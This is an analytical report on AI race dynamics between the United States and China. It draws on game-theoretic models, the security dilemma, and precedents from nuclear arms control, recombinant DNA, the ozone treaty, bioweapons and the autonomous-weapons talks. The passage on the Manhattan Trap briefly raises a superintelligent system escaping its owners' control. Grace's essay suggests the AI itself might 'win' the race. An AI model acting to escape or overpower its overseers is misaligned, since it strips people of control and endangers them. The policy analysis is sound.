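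A government may also take more risks when it is behind a hostile rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is weak, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly capable, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency. On this view, if the United States and China are hostile enough, an American policy of keeping China just behind could be more dangerous than either a large lead or a tie.

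Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the risk, or even raise it, because states respond by using more dangerous versions. In the two-state game, suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if one state races and 40% if both do. The states trust each other and both hold back, so the chance of disaster is zero. Then engineers find a better way to control AI, and the risks fall to 20% and 30%. A lone racer now gets 60, more than the 50 it gets when both hold back, and racing is also the best response if the other state races. Both states therefore race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%. A large enough improvement in safety would still be worth having, but safety research alone can't be relied on to make a race safe, particularly if it removes the fear that was holding the states back.

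### The security dilemma

Jervis explained how states can end up in an arms race or a war even when each only wants to keep what it has. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have few ways to protect themselves that don't threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. The Germans noticed this threat, while the British often overlooked it. An AI model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them might create the same problem, because officials in Beijing could reasonably worry that it also finds flaws in Chinese software.

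Each of Jervis's conditions for cooperation corresponds to part of the two-state game. States are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from racing alone, lose less when the other side cheats, suffer more when both race, and expect each other to cooperate.

He thinks fear of being exploited is the strongest force. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated. Otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". They disagreed about how much harm coming second would do. Governments can reduce that harm for AI by protecting their networks and making their nuclear forces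 harder to find. This is another argument for resilience, and it applies whether or not AI is a normal technology.

Making a race more dangerous doesn't always stop states from racing. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if one state races and 50% if two do. Racing alone has a payoff of 80, but if both race, each gets −25, which is worse than the −10 from giving way. This is the game of Chicken, in which each state wants to race if the other will give way, so each tries to convince the other that it will race no matter what. Public promises to win are an obvious way to do that, and a leader who has made them may find it hard to back down.

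Jervis also asks whether attack is easier than defence, and whether states can tell the weapons for one from the weapons for the other.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defensive weapons look the same | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may be able to feel safe together |
| They look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

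AI probably belongs in the top row, because the same model can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. It is harder to judge which column it belongs in, because we don't know whether it will favour offence or defence. Jervis thought missile submarines were stabilising because their missiles are little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could build what it needed without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. He worried that better methods of hunting submarines would undermine this stability, and many people now fear that AI will provide them. If Fearon is right that a well-prepared defender could frustrate such a search, defence keeps its advantage and the dilemma is milder.

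Leaders can also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 they thought attack had a big advantage. Jervis argues that defence was so strong that Europe could have been doubly stable, with defence both stronger than attack and distinguishable from it, if leaders had understood the technology of the time. A government that overestimates what AI can do in war could make a similar mistake. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. A government that understands the dilemma knows that its rival *may* be frightened, but it still has to find out whether that is true.

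### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it defeats the case for racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which a congressional commission on China had proposed as a model for an American programme to build AGI.

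They find two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, before rivals could catch up, and defeat their nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments are rational, care above all about survival, and understand what superintelligence would do, since without that understanding they would have no reason to race.

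If rivals understand this too, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not understand what was happening, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spies could also end the American lead by stealing the model, but if they can't steal it, rivals have more reason to attack.

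A state that got past this danger could still lose control of a system it had built, because a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap that would produce a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

Even a system that stayed under control would threaten democracy, because the few people who directed it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

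Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too, so they think even imperfect verification could be enough.

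That figure is low because a lone racer gains little in their example. They don't estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy would make both states prefer restraint. In the two-state game, a 10% risk isn't enough, and both states race. They reach a different result because they assume that states care above all about survival. If winning alone were worth only 50, the same as sharing, a lone racer would get 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is less than 50 however small the risk. The trap therefore applies best to governments that race purely out of fear. It applies less well to governments that also want to win, and Trump's reported remark that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" seems to reflect more than fear.

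Fear can be enough to keep a state racing, however, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build. If it thought China's chance of building was 5%, it would hold back, even though its estimate of its own risk hadn't changed.

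The argument also covers only part of the actual race. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in 2024 that most of Washington wanted a general lead in technology, not superintelligence. A gradual advantage gives rivals time to catch up, so they have less reason to attack in desperation. But a government could reach superintelligence without choosing to, by supporting one useful improvement after another. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to limit because it would stand out from civilian AI. That seems doubtful if superintelligence is developed from the frontier models that companies already sell.

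### Is AI an arms race at all?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks that calling AI an arms race concedes too much, because an arms race has a prize worth having. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay for Time, Grace (2023) argued that the ultimate winner of this race might be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she admits that this point is hard to get across. The companies are going fast and say that they are racing, so denying it can sound absurd. But she disputes that going fast is in even their own interest, and the fact that they are doing it doesn't show that it is.

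Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also argues that restraint doesn't always require heroic cooperation. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it is bad for them, and no treaty is needed to stop them. Stigma can also deter people from doing things they see some benefit in. She gives examples of valuable technologies that societies have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning. The sand example matches the last row of the table of confidence levels, where the danger is so great that a state should hold back even if its rival races.

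A government can overlook the possibility that neither side races. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned that neither might. A planner who has already decided that AI is a race could easily leave out the same option.

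Grace's objection is a persuasive reply to people who say that racing is inevitable, but it doesn't show that governments will stop. A country that bans cloning gives up some benefits, but it doesn't expect a neighbour with clones to conquer it, so her examples are weak evidence about technologies that offer a large military advantage. And people stop eating sand only because they agree about what it does to them. Governments that put the risk from AI at 10% would believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true risk were 80%. Grace allows for this when she says that the people in charge may be committed to being wrong.

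*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later forum post, restates her objection and criticizes most of the debate for still assuming a prisoner's dilemma. It treats the nuclear arms race as a real one. Katzke and Futerman are less sure of that contrast because they think many ordinary arms races are also trust dilemmas. The payoffs that governments believe they face matter more than the name of the game, but officials rarely write those payoffs down.

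### Could governments make losing less frightening?

The payoffs may be open to change. The economist Wim Naudé, summarising his work with Nicola Dimitri in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI* (2019), reasons that only the strongest teams will enter when research is very expensive and only the winner gets a prize. Those few teams may still compete hard enough to neglect safety.

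Naudé suggests that governments could refuse to buy from firms that ignored safety and promise to buy a "less-than-best" system, which would give the runners-up a second prize. He would also tax the winner more heavily the less friendly its AI was. At a high enough rate, the tax would amount to nationalisation, so a firm that neglected safety would risk losing its product to the state.

In the two-state game, a prize for second place reduces a state's fear of losing but not its temptation to win. Suppose the risks are 30% and 40%, and the loser now gets 40 instead of 0. The confidence a state needs to hold back then falls from 67% to 29%. But if the risks are 10% and 20%, racing alone still yields 80, and both states still race.

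A second prize may also attract more racers. Naudé himself says that it would justify more investment and so increase the teams' capabilities, which could bring dangerous systems closer. Adding teams also makes disaster more likely in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A prize would avoid this problem if it rewarded holding back rather than nearly building superintelligence.

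There is also nobody to enforce a deal between states to share the prize. A court can enforce a government's purchasing contract with a firm, but the winner of a race between the United States and China would have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed to. Stafford and Trager describe a way around this in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. They find that both sides will sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement. The pact should be easier to trust if the leader shares its discoveries a few at a time, since Jervis points out that breaking a large bargain into small ones limits what either side can lose if the other cheats. With AI, the difficulty would be finding discoveries that are valuable enough to persuade the laggard to hold back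 but don't also help it build the system it has promised not to build.

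## How long did governments take to adapt to nuclear weapons?

The nuclear arms race is the best-documented race that governments knew was dangerous at the time. The United States passed a law on atomic energy one year after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The nuclear powers agreed on their first limits on testing 18 years after the bombing, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the missiles they aimed at each other about 27 years after it.

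| Date | Event | Step of response |
|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Niels Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt | Recognition by a scientist, whose advice leaders reject |
| June 1945 | Franck Report | Recognition inside the bomb project |
| March to June 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan | Official recognition; verified limits proposed but not agreed |
| August 1946 | US Atomic Energy Act | Binding rules at home |
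| August 1949 | Soviet test, which American aircraft detect | Capacity to measure a rival's progress |
| January 1950 | Truman's hydrogen bomb decision | Restraint considered and refused |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Recognition becomes urgent |
| June 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | None of the five, but a safeguard against accidental war |
| August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | First shared limit |
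| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Verified limits, mostly on states without the bomb |
| May 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Verified limits on the rivals' strategic forces |

### Early warnings and quick laws

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the American-British bomb project in 1943. In a memorandum he recalled in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He met Roosevelt in August 1944 and left thinking he had made an impact, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek an agreement, and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked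 nothing to the Russians (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*).

Seven scientists on the project in Chicago tried again the following June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an agreement an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. The scientists thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They proposed demonstrating the weapon to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island before anyone used it on a city. The project's authorities inked out some of the report's sentences.

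The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, much as the Chicago scientists had predicted. American intelligence analysts were less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and according to the CIA that estimate hardly changed until the test. The National Security Archive reports that by then they considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they had opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests.

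Congress moved faster. It admitted in the opening lines of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, but it still created a civilian commission to run the industry and a Joint Committee of both houses to oversee it. This shows that legislators can act before they understand a technology, although the government already owned the whole industry, so there were few private firms to object. The Act also decided who would control American bombs but didn't limit their number. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

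The best early opportunity for restraint came after the first Soviet atomic test. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and his fellow government advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, which they thought unnecessary and morally problematic. Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, and a more advanced design in November 1955. So Truman's decision gave the United States a lead of between nine months and three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

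### Why the Baruch Plan failed

American officials had proposed a radical alternative to the race in 1946. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a way to ban the bomb and inspect for cheating, but decided that inspection alone would not work because reactors and bombs need many of the same materials and plants. A single uranium enrichment plant under national control would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fail to recognise a factory that used a principle they did not know.

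The Acheson-Lilienthal Report based its plan on controlling uranium, which every nuclear program needed. An international authority would own the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. This would make inspection simpler, because any country running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant's stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The plan thus addressed the fear Jervis thought most important, that of being exploited by a partner who cheats.

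Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the report but left mining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then settle how to check compliance. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

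Any order of the steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept making bombs and gave them up only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's order would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

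Inspection created a similar problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given Washington enough information to reassure it without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Information about where reactors were could also have been used to choose targets. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals favoured a preventive war. According to one audience member, even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in a speech that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American ignorance may have helped to keep the peace, because solid information about Soviet progress could have become a reason to strike. Better ways to measure a rival's programme can therefore be dangerous if the government that has them is thinking of attacking.

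Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was already collapsing. In early 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

American domestic politics made things worse. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he hired friends who knew little about atomic matters. He then made the veto his main issue, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Meanwhile, the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of their time lobbying for civilian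 control of atomic energy at home.

### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Carnegie Endowment (2005) also stresses that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty.

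In November 1946, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control of atomic weapons, with special inspection bodies. But the paper warns that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. A reasonable-sounding counterproposal also helped to deny the United States a propaganda victory.

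Both leaders understood that the bomb was enormously important, but Stalin seems to have seen it mainly as a source of power. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not appear to fear its destructive effects or an arms race. In the two-state game, he would have preferred to race whatever his rival did, and a fairer sequence of steps would not have changed his mind. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced a deal, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who worried far more about the long term.

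This seems right about the plans that governments discussed in 1946. It is less certain for 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were allies and nobody had used the bomb, because Roosevelt never tried Bohr's approach. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Oppenheimer thought the Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of the explanation, but he still wanted Americans to ask why they had failed at something so important to them. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer blamed Washington for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for calling for openness while keeping its own secrets.

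### Why limits became possible later

By 1963 some of these obstacles had shrunk. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and signed the test ban with Britain in August. The two leaders had seen how easily they could lose control of events, which gave them a reason to act while the crisis was still fresh in their minds. They had learned little from it about what the bomb could do.

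Satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling had also made inspectors less necessary, because each side could watch the other from outside its borders. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which outsiders had a good chance of detecting. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The nuclear powers had already paused testing from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty, so the first shared restraint arguably came after 13 years. But the pause had no agreed system of verification, and the Soviet Union ended it.

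The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. The agency's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian material to make them. The states that already had the bomb promised to negotiate on disarmament but kept their arsenals. Like export controls, the treaty puts most of the burden on other countries.

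By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, which made an agreement easier to reach. SALT I froze missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, leaving the Soviet Union with more than the United States. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. Both sides used satellites to check compliance. That year the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study, *The Baruch Plan*, which reviewed the failure of 1946 so that the United States would be better prepared for the next round of talks.

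How long this took depends on where the clock starts.

| Milestone | After Bohr's memorandum | After Hiroshima | Compared with the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years before |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 19 years | 18 years | 14 years after |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | 28 years | 27 years | 23 years after |

The last column is the most useful for judging whether governments acted in time, because a war between two nuclear powers became possible only once the Soviet Union also had the bomb. The United States had domestic rules by then, but the first shared limits came 14 years later. The delay was longer by the stricter standard of inspections, which did not begin at the two countries' missile sites until 1988.

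The limits also had large gaps. Testing continued underground. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries could put several warheads on each missile. The world had well over 50,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.

### How not using the bomb became normal

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the idea that leaders don't attack because they fear retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this explanation "either wrong or incomplete", and argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that a norm also held leaders back. Her later book of the same title compares four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991.

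These cases are a good test of deterrence as an explanation because fear of retaliation was weak in some of them. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq in 1991 had nuclear weapons, so deterrence alone does not easily explain why the United States did not use its own. Defenders of deterrence can reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies and that conventional weapons were enough to defeat Iraq. Tannenwald also discusses a broader rationalist explanation, that even purely self-interested states would want a convention against using nuclear weapons because the weapons are uniquely destructive and there is no defence against them.

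Surveys and experiments on public opinion give only limited support for the nuclear taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes an impressive but contested body of research in which moral limits affect public attitudes to nuclear use less than one might expect. The article also criticises the choice between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations because it hides the different ways leaders come to use or reject the weapons. Fear and morality could easily have supported each other, since a general who rejects a nuclear strike as too dangerous makes it less normal for the next general to suggest one.

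The norm against using nuclear weapons developed over time. Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* explains that people only gradually came to see nuclear weapons as a separate category. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders authority to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him. Franck and his colleagues had noticed a possible model for the norm in 1945. The United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan.

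The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small community of American strategists and scientists did much to develop and spread norms about arms control. Their idea was that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely without disarming or becoming friends. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration, and others argued for the idea at private meetings with Soviet scientists. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race by encouraging the other side to build more missiles. His government signed a treaty based on that argument five years later.

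Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, describes this kind of change as learning. In simple learning, a government finds a better way to pursue the same goal, such as building a missile that is harder to destroy. In complex learning, it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities, for example by accepting that its own safety depends partly on its rival feeling safe. Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the design of deterrent forces. Agreements and learning also affected each other, so governments could learn something from a modest treaty that made the next one easier.

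Adler's account helps explain where the ideas came from, but the process still looks slow. Bohr had the central idea in 1944, and experts could explain it well by about 1960, but governments didn't limit their strategic forces until 1972. Having good advisers ready seems to help most when a crisis or a change of leader makes governments willing to listen.

### How much was luck?

Tannenwald accepts that luck played a part in the long period without nuclear use. One of the closest calls came during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain wanted to arm it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

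The absence of nuclear war in the 23 years between the first Soviet test and SALT I is only weak evidence that the annual risk was 1% rather than 5%. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of getting through the period without one was about 79% at an annual risk of 1%, 50% at 3%, and 31% at 5%.

Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. The Belfer Center's *Defusing Nuclear Menace*, written after 42 years without a general war, points out that if deterrence failed the next day, any survivor would conclude that the failure had been inevitable. The record shows only that governments survived many years between recognising the danger and limiting it. Nobody knows how likely they were to survive, and it would be reckless to plan on surviving another gap of the same length.

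### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Governments had several advantages in adapting to nuclear weapons that they may not have with AI. One was that Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory. AI has had alarming incidents, but nothing comparable to destroying a city. But a demonstration can also speed up a race. Stalin launched his crash programme in the same month as the bombing.

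States also owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies are developing frontier models and already have hundreds of millions of customers. Congress could reorganise atomic energy in 1946 without disrupting offices and hospitals across the country, but it would find that much harder to do with AI.

The planners of 1946 could build their scheme around uranium, a scarce material, though it turned out to be more abundant than they thought. They also wrongly believed it was technically possible to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Even so, a state that wanted a bomb needed mines and huge plants. Advanced chips may be AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but they are in use all over the world, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it.

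The nuclear race also moved more slowly than the AI race. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States still had fewer than 20 bombs, and its monopoly lasted four years. The best Chinese AI developers are only months behind the American leaders. Nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a state can retaliate after any attack, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits in 1972, even unequal ones. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

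Some differences from the nuclear case should make it easier for governments to adapt to AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less. Governments can also copy arrangements that their predecessors had to invent. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a related lesson from 1946, that international plans for AI should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. The test ban supports both suggestions, because it did not cover the tests that would have required foreign inspectors.

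In Summerscales's article, Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asks whether AI is now where nuclear weapons were in September 1945. If it was when the article appeared in January 2026, and governments take as long as they did with nuclear weapons, they will agree on their first shared limits about 18 years later, around the start of 2044. Most of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems by 2032, so governments would have to move about three times as fast to agree on limits by then.

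## What do other dangerous technologies and crises show?

Nuclear weapons are only one case, and governments may have been unusually slow or unusually lucky with them. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, how policymakers had handled other events that resembled the invention of AGI, hoping the answer would help it judge how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other problems.

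### Sinick's search for parallels

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that a good historical parallel would share:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a hard coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
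5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick learned more from the 2008 financial crisis than from any other case he looked at. Banks, regulators and rating agencies would all have had to behave differently to prevent it. It hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many in power, who still failed to foresee and stop it. Sinick noticed two failings that could recur with AI. Senior officials were overconfident and ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. Some risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each could treat them as somebody else's job. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will handle AI well.

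The 2008 financial crisis counts against the argument that leaders will be careful with AI because a disaster would hit them too. But leaders' incentives in 2008 were mixed, since some of the key figures collected large bonuses and nobody expected to die. Incentives in AI are similarly mixed, because the people best placed to spot trouble are often making money from the boom.

Sinick learned less from the other cases. Severe geomagnetic storms can damage satellites and other infrastructure, but the highest estimate he found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, far less than the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 crisis cost Americans alone. Global cooperation eradicated smallpox in 1979, but people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it. Sinick set climate change aside mainly because most of the harm will fall on poor people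 in poor countries, which gives policymakers less personal reason to act. He thought leaders had made many bad decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, and that even a 1% chance of nuclear war would count against them.

MIRI acknowledged that the work was shallow. Sinick based his view of the 2008 financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and for the ozone layer he summarised the first 100 pages of another. MIRI published after only a few cases to get feedback, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

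The sixth feature on the list is also a problem because anyone who already believes that AI could kill everyone will find nearly every past danger too small to compare. That rules out cases that might still be informative, such as how governments prepare for a rare storm that scientists have warned them about.

### Five cases compared

Among these cases, the quickest response came from scientists who could restrain their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared making a dangerous microbe by accident. Researchers seem to have kept the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The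 US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976. These bound only laboratories that took federal money, but hardly any company had a product at stake yet.

Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased out these chemicals.

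Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and American officials estimated that the health benefits would outweigh the costs even if no other country joined. The United States was better off holding back regardless of what its rivals did, so it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. MIRI thought policymakers might have solved this global problem surprisingly quickly, though people still debate whether they acted soon enough.

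With biological weapons, the main rivals were also military enemies. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Britain had proposed a ban in 1968, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. Its scientists adopted the recombinant DNA methods that the Asilomar conference had tried to make safe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

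The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) notes that a state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. However, the Soviet Union had a veto there. The paper still counts the ban among the most successful arms control agreements, because almost every agreement has some violators. That is fair if success means that most countries comply. In a race between two powers, it matters far more whether the main rival complies, and in this case the main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated for almost 20 years.

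Governments have responded more slowly to climate change. A panel of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. According to MIRI, it was still unclear in the early 1970s whether pollution was warming or cooling the planet, and a strong scientific consensus did not form until 2001. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding emissions targets. The United States never ratified it, China had no target, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its own. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

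Campaigners began warning about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, before most armies had them. Goose's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* dates the first widespread public debate to a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012. Governments have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a deal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules at a conference in November 2026.

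The majority of states did not get legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how they gave way step by step. By 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words as well. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Governments now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may or may not be binding. Løvold belongs to a group that wants a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

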